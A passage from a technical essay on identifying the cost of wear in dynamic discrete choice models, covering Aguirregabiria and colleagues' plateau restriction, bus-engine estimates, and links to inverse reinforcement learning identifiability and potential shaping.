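| Taste for j and cost of buying | 2n + 1 periods, one purchase | 2n + 1 periods, one purchase | 0 |
| Wear before the purchase | −b(1 + … + (n−1)) | −b(1 + … + n) | +bn |
| Wear after the purchase | −b(1 + … + (n+1)) | −b(1 + … + n) | −b(n+1) |
| Continuation values before the purchase | v(2) + … + v(n) | v(2) + … + v(n+1) | −v(n+1) |
| Continuation value of the purchase | v(1) | v(1) | 0 |
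| Continuation values after the purchase | v(2) + … + v(n+2) | v(2) + … + v(n+1) | +v(n+2) |
| Durations that set the denominators | 1 to n, then 1 to n+1 | 1 to n+1, then 1 to n | 0 |

Adding up the last column gives

log P(A) − log P(B) = −b + v(n+2) − v(n+1)

Aguirregabiria's paper reaches the same result, but its equation 44, which gives the log-probability of B, has a misprint: the second sum of wear costs should run to n, not n − 1. As printed, the equation would make the wear term in the difference −(n+1)b instead of −b.

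If everyone is myopic, all continuation values are zero and the log odds equal −b, so the observer can infer how much wear lowers the reward, however much people's tastes differ. In the group where half of the runners replaced their shoes 60% of the time and the other half 10%, both histories are equally likely for every runner. The log odds are therefore 0, and the observer no longer thinks that shoes improve with age.

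If people look ahead, v(n+2) − v(n+1) remains because A leaves the person with an item one period older than the item in B. This difference varies from person to person, since lasting tastes and discount factors both affect it.

In the shoe example with n = 1, A means buying at once and then keeping the new pair twice, and B means keeping, buying and keeping. For the runner who pays 1.73, the log odds of A against B are −0.753, the same drop that the previous section split into 0.500 of present wear and 0.253 of continuation value. For any one person, these log odds equal the change in the log odds of keeping between durations n and n + 1. Comparing histories removes the problem of lasting tastes, but it still does not separate the present effect of wear from its effect on continuation value.

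For the runner who dislikes shopping, the log odds are −0.900. If the population has equal numbers of both runners, all starting with new shoes, the observer finds log odds of −0.79. An observer who assumed the runners were myopic would put the first step of wear at 0.79, although it is 0.50 for everyone. A different mix of the same two runners would give a different estimate.

If items never improve with age, an older item can't have a higher continuation value than a newer one, so v(n+2) − v(n+1) is zero or negative for everyone. The myopic reading therefore gives an upper limit on the cost of wear.

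### What forward-looking choice takes away

No choice of histories can separate the continuation value of keeping an item from the present loss due to wear. In the log-probability of any history, each decision to keep an item of duration d contributes both the loss, −f(d), and the continuation value, v(d+1), so any comparison that includes f(d) also includes v(d+1) with the same weight. Switching costs can be separated from continuation values because they depend on both the old brand and the new one, whereas the continuation value depends only on the new one. The observer can therefore compare histories that have the same number of purchases of each brand but different numbers of switches.

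Aguirregabiria and colleagues turn this into a series of propositions about what the conditional likelihood method can recover from T decisions per person:

| What past choices affect | If everyone is myopic | If people may look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, only the last choice matters | Entry cost plus exit cost | Entry cost plus exit cost |
| Two options, duration matters | Effect of duration at T − 2 durations | Nothing |
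| Several options, only the last choice matters | Combinations of switching costs | The same combinations |
| Several options, duration matters | Combinations of switching costs, and effects of duration | Combinations of switching costs between different options |

For instance, if each person makes seven decisions between two options, a researcher who assumes myopia can recover the effect of duration at five different durations. Without that assumption, the researcher can't recover any of the five.

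In their proof, the summary that absorbs people's tastes under myopia consists of the starting state, the last choice and the number of times the person faced each duration. Histories with the same summary can still end at different durations, and this variation reveals the effect of wear. When people look ahead, the summary must also include the final duration, because the continuation value depends on it. Every decision to keep an item at duration d takes the person to duration d + 1, so people matched on all the durations they reached, including the last, have also kept items equally often at each duration. They have therefore experienced the same wear, which leaves no variation to reveal its effect.

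In the last row of the table, switching costs do not cancel, for the reason already given. Suppose a worker who starts out unemployed can choose among several occupations. In one history, the worker stays out of work for another period, then enters occupation j, then occupation k. In the other, the worker enters j, then spends a period out of work, then enters k. Both histories include a first period in j, a first period in k and one period out of work, so the continuation values cancel even if experience in an occupation raises pay. The log odds measure how much more or less it costs to move directly from j to k than to go through unemployment.

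These propositions concern only the conditional likelihood method. The proposition for two options with duration states that the effects of duration are not identified, but its proof shows only that nothing is left to compare once the summary has accounted for people's tastes, so another method might still identify them. Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2019), in a revised manuscript, keep that wording but introduce the proposition as a result about the conditional likelihood approach. Aguirregabiria mentions that a newer technique, functional differencing, has recovered parameters in some models where conditional likelihood apparently cannot.

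For wear of unknown shape, however, no method that uses only choice histories can succeed. As the previous section showed, runners with a δ of 0.9 and a first step of wear of 0.500 can produce exactly the same histories as runners with a δ of 0.5 and a first step of 0.612. Because fixed effects leave the discount factor unrestricted, they allow for both groups, and an observer cannot determine from the histories which first step is right. If wear must follow a straight line, this counterexample no longer applies, and the failure of A and B shows only that this particular comparison does not work.

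The only obstacle is therefore the difference v(n+2) − v(n+1). People's tastes would cancel if this difference were the same for everyone, but unless it were also zero, the observer would recover wear plus a piece of continuation value. Tastes enter the continuation value in such a complicated way that Aguirregabiria and colleagues see no assumption about rewards that would make the difference the same for everyone without making it zero. One assumption that would make it zero is that wear stops mattering after a certain duration.

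## Which restriction on depreciation removes the continuation value?

Aguirregabiria and colleagues assume that each option has a finite duration d* after which further time makes no difference to the present reward. In terms of the depreciation function,

f(d) = f(d*) for every d ≥ d*

This is the *plateau restriction*. It puts no limits on f before d*, so wear can build up steadily, all at once or irregularly. Each option can have its own d*. The shoes in the example lose 0.5 of reward a month up to d = 3 and then get no worse, so they satisfy the restriction with d* = 3.

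Depreciation clearly plateaus for some products. Detergent, for example, can't depreciate any further once the bottle is empty. It is less clear that shoes or bus engines ever stop getting worse.

### Why the continuation values are equal

Suppose two runners have the same tastes and the same δ, but one has shoes at duration d* and the other has shoes five months older. The second runner can copy every decision the first one makes. While they keep their shoes, each loses f(d*) a month. If they buy, each pays c for a new pair, and from then on they are in the same position. The taste shocks have the same distribution at every duration, so neither runner gains an advantage from them.

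The second runner can copy the first and so expect at least as much total reward. The first can also copy the second, so both expect the same amount, and V(d* + 5) = V(d*). The same argument works for any other gap, so V(d) and the continuation value v(d) = δV(d) are the same at every duration from d* onwards. States like these, which offer the same rewards from now on, are *value-equivalent*.

The proof holds for any tastes and any δ. A runner who hates shopping and one who enjoys it value a worn-out pair differently, but neither cares whether the pair is at d* or five months past it. The observer can therefore leave the distribution of tastes and discount factors unrestricted, as fixed effects require.

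The depreciation function must be flat, and the cost of replacement must also stop depending on age. If a dealer pays less for a ten-year-old car than for a nine-year-old one, the two cars are not value-equivalent, even if they drive equally well. Aguirregabiria and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the cost of switching does not depend on duration.

### The last step of wear

The histories A and B from the previous section both start with a purchase and contain one more, which comes after n − 1 months without a purchase in A and after n in B. If wear can have any shape, comparing them gives

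log P(A) − log P(B) = −[f(n+1) − f(n)] + v(n+2) − v(n+1)

Now set n = d* − 1. The continuation values become v(d*+1) and v(d*), which are equal under the plateau restriction, so

log P(A) − log P(B) = −[f(d*) − f(d*−1)]

The right-hand side is the negative of the last step of wear, and it is the same for everyone. We can separate it from the continuation value because a person's next state reaches the plateau one month before their present reward does. Someone who keeps shoes at d* − 1 loses less this month than someone who keeps them at d*, but both start next month on the plateau.

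For the shoes in the example, n is 2. A runner with history A keeps the new pair once, buys, and then keeps the next pair three times. A runner with history B keeps the new pair twice, buys, and keeps the next pair twice. Among 1,000 people with one of these histories, about 378 will have A and 622 will have B. The log odds are −0.5, so the last step of wear is 0.5. The table shows the log odds for different values of n:

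| Who is in the data | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runners who pay 1.73, δ = 0.9 | −0.753 | −0.500 | 0 |
| Runners who pay 4, δ = 0.9 | −0.900 | −0.500 | 0 |
| Equal numbers of both | −0.79 | −0.500 | 0 |
| Myopic runners with the same wear, any tastes | −0.500 | −0.500 | 0 |

The log odds depend on who is in the data when n = 1, but are the same in every row when n = 2.

The conditional likelihood method failed without the plateau because it had to match people on every duration they reached, so matched people never differed in wear. Aguirregabiria and colleagues show that, with the plateau, the method can treat all durations from d* onwards as one. A runner whose record ends with shoes at d = 4 matches one whose record ends at d = 3. Their records can still differ in wear, because one may have kept shoes at d = 2 and d = 3 while the other kept shoes at d = 2 twice.

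This also makes more records usable. Suppose one runner keeps a new pair once, buys, and keeps the next pair four times, while another keeps a new pair twice, buys, and keeps the next pair three times. The durations they faced differ only beyond the point at which wear levels off. Comparing these histories gives −0.5 as well.

Even so, the plateau recovers only one step of wear, far less than an assumption of myopia would.

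### What the plateau leaves open

The plateau restriction says nothing about the steps before the last one, and no method that uses only choice histories can recover them without a further assumption. To prove this, take any forward-looking runner whose wear has a plateau, and let D(d) be this runner's log odds of keeping a pair of duration d. Then construct a myopic runner with

- replacement cost D(1)
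- depreciation function D(1) − D(d)

For this runner, the value of keeping exceeds the value of replacing by D(1) − [D(1) − D(d)] = D(d). The two runners therefore choose to keep with the same probability at every duration, so any given history has the same probability for both.

The myopic runner also satisfies the plateau restriction. The forward-looking runner's log odds are constant from d* onward because the present loss and the continuation value of keeping are both constant there, so the myopic runner's depreciation function also levels off at d*. The last step in depreciation is the same for both runners, but each earlier step is larger for the myopic runner by v(d+1) − v(d+2), the fall in continuation value.

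In the example, the construction produces the myopic runner from earlier, whose first step is 0.753 instead of 0.500. Both runners' shoes stop getting worse at d = 3, so the plateau restriction cannot rule out either.

Even though wear has to be the same for everyone, a mixed population leaves room for several explanations, because fixed effects let each person have their own δ. Shared wear does rule out everyone in the third row of the table being myopic, since the two kinds of runner would then need different first steps, 0.753 and 0.900, to make the choices they do. But both kinds would make exactly the same choices if the first step were 0.612 for everyone and δ were 0.5 for the runners who buy more readily and 0.65 for the others, given suitable replacement costs. The same reasoning works for any first step between about 0.47 and 0.75.

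### What the straight line adds

In the 2022 paper on demand, Aguirregabiria assumes more than the plateau restriction. Under Assumption 3, the loss from wear rises by the same amount b each period until d* and is constant from then on. The plateau removes the continuation value from the comparison at n = d* − 1, which reveals the last increase in the loss. Because the increases are all equal, this also gives every earlier one.

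If shoes reach a plateau but their wear is not linear before it, the observer still infers the last step correctly. Suppose a pair loses 0.8 in its first month, when the cushioning goes flat, 0.2 in its second, and nothing afterward. The comparison at n = 2 correctly gives 0.2 for the second month's loss. An observer who assumed linear wear would conclude that the first step was also 0.2 and put the total loss at 0.4 instead of 1.

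The last step is enough for some purposes. A manufacturer deciding whether to make a shoe whose third month is as good as its second needs to know only how much runners dislike the decline from the second month to the third. Predicting what would happen if shoes lasted twice as long requires both the whole depreciation function and δ.

### Recovering the discount factor from one long record

Aguirregabiria's paper recovers the cost of wear but does not try to recover discount factors. But the same two assumptions together have consequences for δ, which the calculations below derive.

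Start with a single person whose record is long enough to show the replacement probability p(d) at each duration. As derived earlier, the first step of wear is

f(2) − f(1) = D(1) − D(2) − δ[log p(3) − log p(2)]

For the runner who pays 1.73, this is 0.753 − 0.281δ. The last step is 0.500 whatever δ is, because p(3) and p(4) are equal. If wear follows a straight line, the first step must also be 0.500, so

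δ = (0.753 − 0.500) / 0.281 = 0.9

This is the correct value. For the runner who dislikes shopping, the same calculation gives (0.900 − 0.500)/0.444, which is also 0.9. The ratio is the weight the runner gives to next month. Its numerator is the part of the drop in log odds that present wear can't explain, and its denominator is how much an extra month of age lowers the value of next month's position, before discounting.

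The observer needs the plateau to learn the size of a step, and the straight line to apply the last step's size to the first. There must also be at least two steps. In the first example, shoes were either new or worn, so wear had a plateau at d* = 2. The observer could recover the single step of wear but had no earlier step from which to infer δ.

With three or more steps, each step before the last gives its own estimate of δ. If the estimates disagree, the assumption of straight-line depreciation is wrong. Even with two steps, the observer can sometimes detect this error. For the shoes that lose 0.8 and then 0.2, the formula gives a δ above 3, which is impossible.

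However, a small departure from linear wear can go unnoticed and still change the estimate of δ. If the first step were 0.55 instead of 0.5, the same choice probabilities would imply a δ of 0.72. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the reason for believing that wear is linear.

The calculation is also sensitive to sampling error because it divides by 0.281. An error of 0.05 in the estimated drop in log odds changes δ by about 0.18. Few people replace anything often enough, under unchanging conditions, for the drop to be estimated even that precisely.

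### What a mixed population reveals about looking ahead

With short records from many people, the observer does not know any one person's replacement probabilities, so they can't do this calculation for each person. They can still use the comparisons at different values of n to test whether everyone is myopic.

If everyone is myopic and wear is linear up to the plateau, the log odds are −b at every n before d*. An observer who assumes a plateau and linear wear before it can estimate b at n = d* − 1 and then check the smaller values of n. The estimate at d* − 1 is correct whether or not people look ahead. In the population with equal numbers of the two runners, the log odds are −0.5 at n = 2 but −0.79 at n = 1. The extra 0.29 must come from continuation values, so at least some of these runners look ahead.

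The size of the gap does not measure anyone's δ, because continuation values also depend on tastes. A population in which everyone has a δ of 0.65 and pays 3.61 for a new pair would also have log odds of −0.79 at n = 1 and −0.5 at n = 2, although its members give much less weight to the future than the runners in the mixed population.

The gap does set a minimum for the largest δ in the population. A runner with shoes at d = 3 can copy the decisions of one with shoes at d = 2 and lose at most 0.5 more, all of it in the first month. The difference in value between the two positions is therefore at most 0.5, or 0.5δ after discounting. For the population's log odds to include 0.29 of continuation value, at least one runner's must include that much or more, which requires a δ of at least 0.58.

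This test assumes straight-line depreciation, since myopic runners with a first step of 0.79 and a last step of 0.5 would produce the same two numbers. The observer can avoid that assumption by grouping people by how often they bought shoes in an earlier period. Everyone in the model has the same depreciation function, so if all of them were myopic, frequent and infrequent buyers would have the same log odds at n = 1. If earlier purchases separated the two kinds of runner perfectly, the observer would instead find log odds of −0.753 and −0.900. Tastes affect these log odds only through the continuation value, so the difference shows that some runners look ahead, whatever the shape of the depreciation function.

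The comparison at n = 2 helps to check this conclusion. If infrequent buyers simply minded wear more, which the model rules out, the groups would probably differ at n = 2 as well. If they differ at n = 1 but not at n = 2, forward-looking choice is the more likely explanation.

### Finding the plateau in the data

So far we have assumed the observer knows that shoes stop getting worse at d = 3. Aguirregabiria and colleagues show that the observer can also learn this point, d*, from the choices. Once n reaches d*, A and B have the same wear and the same continuation value, so the log odds are zero. At n = d* − 1, the log odds equal the negative of the last step, which is not zero by the definition of d*. The observer can therefore find d* by adding 1 to the largest n at which the log odds differ from zero. In the table, that n is 2, so d* = 3.

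Converting this n to d* depends on how duration is counted, and the two papers count it differently. In the paper by Aguirregabiria and colleagues, an item has duration 0 at the first decision after a replacement. The example's shoes would then stop getting worse at duration 2, and the paper's Proposition 6 correctly gives d* as the largest n with non-zero log odds.

Aguirregabiria starts the count at 1, as the shoe example does, but reproduces the proposition without adjusting it. For these shoes the printed formula gives d* = 2, although the paper's own definition gives 3. Substituting Assumption 3 into the comparison of A and B confirms that the log odds are −b at n = d* − 1 and zero from n = d* onwards. When duration starts at 1, the correct version is therefore

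d* = 1 + the largest n for which log P(A) − log P(B) is not zero

The paper's formula for the depreciation rate uses n = d* − 1, which agrees with this version. An observer who took d* = 2 from the printed proposition would apply the formula at n = 1. For the mixed population, that observer would report 0.79 as the cost of a month's wear, a figure that includes the continuation value the method is meant to remove.

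The records must also be long enough. A comparison at n takes 2n + 1 decisions after the first purchase, so the observer needs five decisions to see the last step of wear in the example and seven to see the first zero. These decisions can come from any stretch of a longer record, as long as the stretch begins just after a purchase. If the log odds are still non-zero at the largest available n, the plateau may start at that n or well beyond the data. Proposition 6 rules out this problem by assuming that the records are long enough to reach d*.

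The observer can assume less if the log odds are exactly zero at some duration n within the record. Suppose that items never improve with age. Then nobody becomes keener to keep an item as it gets older, so no individual's log odds can be positive. The population's odds are a weighted average of individual odds, so they can equal 1 only if everyone's do. Each person must therefore replace items of duration n and n + 1 at the same rate.

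Because V(d) equals a constant minus log p(d), equal replacement rates also mean that each person values the two durations equally. The comparison at n − 1 requires only this equality, so the observer can recover the step of wear just before the zero without assuming anything about durations nobody in the data reached.

In real data, chance alone will make the log odds differ slightly from zero at every n, so Aguirregabiria and colleagues choose d* by comparing how well different candidates fit. Each candidate leaves the log odds free up to the supposed last step and sets them to zero after that. A later plateau always fits at least as well, because it sets fewer log odds to zero. To offset this advantage, they subtract half the logarithm of the number of people for each free value. This is the Bayesian information criterion, a standard way to choose between models of different size. They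 prove that the probability of choosing the true d* approaches 1 as the number of people grows.

With a limited number of people, a small last step is hard to tell from zero. Aguirregabiria and colleagues cite Benedikt Pötscher's warning that the usual margins of error can mislead here. An observer who overlooks a small last step will put the plateau too early and use a comparison in which the continuation values are not yet equal. For forward-looking people whose items never improve with age, this error makes the cost of the step in question look larger than it is.

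## How well does the method work, and what if depreciation never stops?

Aguirregabiria and colleagues tried the conditional likelihood method on simulated records, where they knew the true cost of wear, and on Rust's bus engines.

### Simulated buses

Each simulated dataset follows 1,000 buses. The cost of keeping an engine rises by 1 each period for three periods and then levels off, and δ is 0.95. In the main design, the replacement cost varies across buses, with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. The researchers generated 1,000 such datasets and estimated the cost of wear using data from periods 1 to 7, 1 to 14, or 8 to 21. Records that begin in period 8 start with engines of different ages, and buses whose engines are expensive to replace tend to start with older ones.

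For comparison, they used two conventional estimators that solve the Bellman equation. One allows for two types of bus, and the other assumes that all buses are alike. The table gives the average estimate of the step, whose true value is 1, with the standard deviation across datasets in brackets:

| Periods used | Conditional likelihood | Two types | All buses alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1.007 (0.144) | 0.978 (0.053) | 0.620 (0.030) |
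| 1 to 14 | 0.994 (0.105) | 0.896 (0.033) | 0.584 (0.023) |
| 8 to 21 | 0.987 (0.115) | 0.857 (0.031) | 0.544 (0.023) |

An observer who treats the buses as alike underestimates wear by about 40%. Aguirregabiria and colleagues add in their 2019 revision that part of this error comes from the scale of the estimates. Differences between buses that the model leaves out look like extra randomness, and rewards in a softmax model are measured relative to randomness, so the estimated rewards shrink.

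The conditional estimates are close to 1 on average in every row, but they vary a lot. In the seven-period records, their typical error (the root mean squared error) is 0.144, against 0.057 for the two-type estimator, even though that estimator assumes the wrong distribution. The researchers call the two comparable, which their own figures don't support. In the longer records, the conditional method has smaller typical errors than the two-type estimator, 0.106 against 0.109 for periods 1 to 14 and 0.115 against 0.147 for periods 8 to 21. In another design, where the buses really do come in two types, both estimators are right on average, but the two-type estimates vary at most a third as much.

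A Hausman test uses the gap between the estimates to check the two-type assumption. The conditional estimate is valid for any distribution of tastes, while the two-type estimate is more precise but valid only if there are two types. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the two-type assumption is probably wrong. At the 5% level, the test rejected two types in 4% of the seven-period datasets, no more than chance would produce, and in 31% and 52% of the longer ones. It rejected the assumption that all buses are alike in 78% of the seven-period datasets and in all of the longer ones.

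In every design, the procedure for finding the plateau chose correctly more than 95% of the time, but in seven-period records it had only two candidates to choose from. Every design also had a real plateau, preceded by a last step as large as the others, so the simulations don't show what happens if depreciation never stops.

### The real buses

For Rust's data, Aguirregabiria and colleagues treated Zurcher as deciding once a year and used engine age instead of mileage, since the two have a correlation of 0.96. Of the 104 buses, 45 never had their engines replaced, so they contribute nothing to the conditional method. The other 59 include 27 with six years of records and 32 with ten.

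The researchers estimated that the cost of keeping an engine rises by 1.70 (standard error 1.02) between its third and fourth annual decisions, and does not rise after that. The 2019 revision reports the same figures.

Their table of choice histories shows where this number comes from. It includes 21 buses with ten-year records and a single replacement between the third and seventh decisions. If the plateau is real and the last step is zero, the replacement is equally likely to fall at any of these five decisions. Zurcher replaced one engine at the third decision and 20 at the later four, an average of five at each later decision, and the logarithm of 5 is 1.61. Adding a bus with two replacements brings the estimate to 1.70. If Zurcher had replaced one more of the 21 engines at the third decision, the estimate would have been about 0.96. If he had replaced none of them then, there would be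 no finite estimate.

The conventional estimators give a much smaller figure for the same step. Their best-fitting versions range from 0.35 to 0.45, depending on the assumed shape of costs, with standard errors of 0.05 to 0.07. The researchers allowed for two types of bus, but their search always ended with one. The Hausman test does not reject the assumption that all buses are alike (p is about 0.2), because the conditional estimate is so imprecise.

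Assuming that costs stop rising too early could also explain the gap. In the conventional fits, costs rise for five or six years, but the conditional method could be applied only with a plateau after the third or fourth step, because ten-year records are too short to show a later one. Suppose the linear version is right, costs rise by 0.36 a year for six years, replacement costs 7.98 and all buses are alike. With a δ of 0.95, as in the simulations, solving this model gives about 48 replacements at the fourth to seventh decisions for every one at the third. An observer who assumed that costs stop rising after the third step would estimate that step at about 2.5, seven times its true size. The high conditional estimate is therefore weak evidence of lasting differences between buses.

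Aguirregabiria's 2022 paper on demand plots the actual weekly prices of a laundry detergent but does not estimate the model on anyone's purchases. Rust's bus data is therefore the only record of real choices that either paper applies the method to.

### What the method needs from the data

In the five months after a purchase, only about 19% of runners who pay 1.73 for new shoes produce one of the two histories that reveal the last step of wear. With 1,000 such runners, the standard error of the estimated step is about 0.15, which is large for a step of 0.5. The full conditional likelihood can use more histories than this pair, but it still gets no information from runners who never replace their shoes.

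A comparison at n takes 2n + 1 decisions, so the last step must also fall within roughly the first half of the record. If bus engines wear for six years, the observer needs 13 annual decisions.

The method requires prices to stay the same throughout the stretch of weeks being compared. If each week has a one-in-five chance that some brand is on promotion, only 33% of five-week stretches and 21% of seven-week stretches have no promotion. Aguirregabiria therefore uses kernel weights, which count people less the more their prices changed. A wide kernel keeps more people but includes some whose continuation values differ between the two histories, while a narrow one leaves few people to compare. Neither helps with a steady trend, because no two periods then match. Aguirregabiria and colleagues assume there are no trends and acknowledge that this can be unrealistic.

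Computation is a smaller problem. The method never solves a Bellman equation, but it must sum over all the histories that share a sufficient statistic. With six options, there are about 8,000 histories over five periods and more than 60 million over ten. Researchers can split long records into shorter ones, though this makes the estimates less precise.

### When the plateau is in the wrong place

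Suppose the observer takes the step from n to n + 1 to be the last, but wear continues. For any one person, the comparison then gives

estimated step = [f(n+1) − f(n)] + [v(n+1) − v(n+2)]

The second bracket is the error, which is the continuation value that an item can still lose. If we assume that shoes stop getting worse at d = 2 instead of d = 3, the first step for the runner who pays 1.73 comes out as 0.753 instead of 0.500.

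The next comparison limits the size of this error. Since V(d) equals a constant minus log p(d), the error is δ[log p(n+2) − log p(n+1)]. A rise in the replacement rate raises its logarithm by less than it lowers the log odds of keeping, so the error is at most δ times the size of the log odds at n + 1. In the example, the log odds at n = 2 are −0.5, so the error at n = 1 can't exceed 0.45. This limit holds whatever happens to shoes at ages nobody in the data has reached. In a mixed population it is only a guide, because the two comparisons give people different weights.

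### Wear that slows but never stops

Many things probably get worse ever more slowly without reaching a plateau. Suppose shoes lose 0.5 in the first month and half as much in each following month, so that the total loss approaches 1. For a runner with a δ of 0.9 who pays 1.73, solving the model gives:

| n | True step | Estimate if this is assumed to be the last step | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.681 | 36% |
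| 2 | 0.250 | 0.330 | 32% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.163 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 29% |

Assuming a later plateau makes the error smaller in absolute terms, but it still settles at about 28% of the step. Each further step is half the size of the one before, is discounted by a factor of 0.9, and affects the runner only if the runner keeps the old pair, which happens 49% of the time. It therefore adds 22% as much as the step before it, and all the later steps together add 28%. A runner who pays 4 keeps old shoes 84% of the time, so the error settles at about 61%. For a myopic runner, the error is zero. The estimate therefore depends again on which runners are in the data, which fixed effects were supposed to prevent.

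The observer won't learn of this from the procedure for choosing d*. With long enough records on 1,000 runners who pay 1.73, the procedure will usually choose d = 2, because it penalizes later plateaus. With 10,000 runners it will usually choose d = 3, and with 100,000, d = 4. More data moves the supposed plateau later, and the reported last step is 30 to 36% too large each time.

### Reasons to believe in a plateau

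The best reason to assume a plateau is knowledge of the item. Milk that has gone off can't spoil any further, and a battery that no longer holds a charge can't get weaker. Satiation may also plateau, for instance once a worker has learned everything they can from a job. But the reward itself has to plateau, and an item can stop changing while being without it keeps getting worse. For example, an empty detergent bottle stays the same while dirty laundry piles up.

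The assumption that depreciation eventually stops looks wrong for some uses. For example, the class of models that Aguirregabiria and colleagues consider includes a firm that decides each period whether to change its price. As long as inflation continues, the real value of an unchanged price keeps falling, and there is no obvious point at which the firm's loss would stop growing.

The observer can use the data for two checks. The first is that the log odds should be zero at every n from d* onwards, though a small departure is very hard to detect. In the example of wear that halves each month, the log odds at n = 5 are −0.04, and the observer would need about 1.7 million records of eleven decisions each to distinguish that from zero with reasonable confidence.

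Comparing frequent with infrequent buyers can reveal forward-looking choice, and it can also expose a false plateau. If the plateau is real, both groups should give the same last step. If it is in the wrong place and people look ahead, the two groups' last steps will generally differ. A match is weaker evidence about the plateau, because myopic people would give the same last step with or without one.

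Log odds of zero at the longest durations support a plateau within the record but are poor evidence about what happens later. Suppose the original shoes stay the same from d = 3 to d = 10 and then fall apart, costing the runner another 2 a month. Myopic runners would not react until the shoes fell apart. A runner with a δ of 0.9 who pays 1.73 would react in advance, but so few of their pairs last that long that the log odds at n = 3 would change by less than 0.01. The observer would miss the collapse, but by the limit derived above, the estimate of the last step before the plateau would also be off by less than 0.01.

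## Does the same confound arise in inverse reinforcement learning, and when does it cause wrong actions?

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes the same softmax choice rule as the economists' models, so it has the same confound. For any forward-looking agent that assigns total value Q(s,a) to each action a in state s, we can construct a myopic agent whose present reward for that action is Q(s,a). The myopic agent adds no continuation value, so its total values are also Q(s,a), and both agents choose every action with the same probability in every state.

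For the runner who pays 1.73 and has a δ of 0.9, this construction gives the myopic runner from the earlier sections, apart from a constant that has no effect. The argument works both for softmax choice and for an agent that always takes the best action, because in both cases the choice depends only on total values.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given set of softmax choices. Under softmax choice, σ log P(a|s) equals the total value of action a minus the value of being in state s. Rearranging gives

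r(s,a) = σ log P(a|s) + V(s) − δ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

They prove that we can put any function of the state into this formula as V. Each V gives exactly one reward, whose true value function is V. We therefore can't learn anything about V from the choices alone. Setting V to zero everywhere gives the reward log P(a|s) from the earlier example (with σ = 1). Setting δ to zero and V to the forward-looking agent's value function gives the myopic agent above.

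Cao and colleagues also argue that many methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator. They mean methods that make the probability of a whole path proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which they liken to assuming that every state has the same value. The criticism seems too strong, because these methods make an action more likely when it opens up many good paths, so the future does affect the choice. It does apply to fitting a one-period softmax model to choices that have lasting effects.

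### Potential shaping

For a known δ, the rewards that fit the same choices differ only by the potential shaping described earlier. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999 to address a problem in training machines. People often add extra rewards as hints, such as points for getting closer to a goal, but the machine may then learn to collect points and never reach the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell looked for hints that can't change which behaviour is best.

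Their solution gives each state s a number h(s), its potential, and adds δh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a history that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extras add up to

[δh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + δ[δh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + δ²[δh(s₃) − h(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, so only −h(s₀) remains. The extras therefore change the value of every possible behaviour from s₀ by the same amount, so the best behaviour doesn't change. Softmax choices don't change either, for the reason given earlier.

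One example is the runner who doesn't mind wear but increasingly enjoys buying new shoes. That runner's reward is the original reward shaped with potentials of −8.55, −9.5 and −10 for shoes at d = 1, 2 and 3.

An unknown δ is one more free number, in addition to the potentials. In the shoe example, assuming that replacement always costs the same and setting f(1) to zero determines all three potentials for any given δ. But δ is still free, so both myopic and forward-looking explanations remain possible.

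The cancellation also fails if someone shapes a reward with one discount factor and plans with another. Suppose that an algorithm infers a reward using δ = 0.90 and a machine then plans with 0.89. We can split the extra reward into two parts:

0.90h(s′) − h(s) = [0.89h(s′) − h(s)] + 0.01h(s′)

The part in brackets is harmless, but the other part acts as a real reward for reaching states with high potential. If h is 1,000 for shoes at d = 3 or more and 0 otherwise, the machine receives a bonus of 10 in every month that leaves the runner in worn shoes at the start of the next, so it would never buy a new pair. With a δ of 0.90, the same reward would have reproduced the runner's choices perfectly.

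### How much harm can a wrong discount factor do?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that an algorithm with the wrong δ is not guaranteed to infer a reward with the same best policies (rules for choosing an action in each state) as the true reward. This surprised them, because researchers usually choose δ somewhat arbitrarily, and the right value is often hard to establish afterwards. They presumed that a nearly correct δ would still give nearly correct results.

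Two years later, they found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) that even this isn't guaranteed. They measured the distance between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if the rewards are almost unrelated. They proved that if the assumed δ is wrong at all, no algorithm based on the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, as long as actions have some effect on what happens next.

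An error in σ, the randomness of the choices, does much less damage because it multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same factor, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this is the only mistake about behaviour that the softmax model can make and still always rank policies correctly.

However, the result on δ concerns the worst case, so one bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. The bad pairs look like the example with a potential of 1,000, which few people would accept as a description of a runner. In the shoe model with a constant replacement cost, by contrast, assuming a δ of 0.95 instead of 0.9 barely changed the inferred wear. Skalse and Abate accept in both papers that restricting the possible rewards could remove the problem. Their 2022 paper gives the extreme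 case of a person rewarded for only one particular transition, where δ doesn't affect which policy is best. Their 2024 paper adds that a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

All of this assumes a constant δ. Skalse and Abate (2025) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that when people discount in other ways, their choices generally don't contain enough information to find the optimal policy.

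### What other kinds of data leave undetermined

Choices are only one source of information about rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what an observer could learn from unlimited amounts of several kinds of data. They take δ and the transition probabilities as known, and let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the present state and action. Their main results are these:

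| Unlimited data on | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Softmax choices | The potential of each state, and how the reward of an action divides between its possible next states |
| Which actions are best in each state | Any change to the reward that leaves the same actions best |
| The total reward of each complete history | The potentials of all states except starting states |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | The same potentials, plus one shared by all starting states |
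| Noisy comparisons of any parts of histories | Only the rewards of transitions that can't happen |

The table leaves out rewards in states that nobody can reach, which most of these data can't reveal either.

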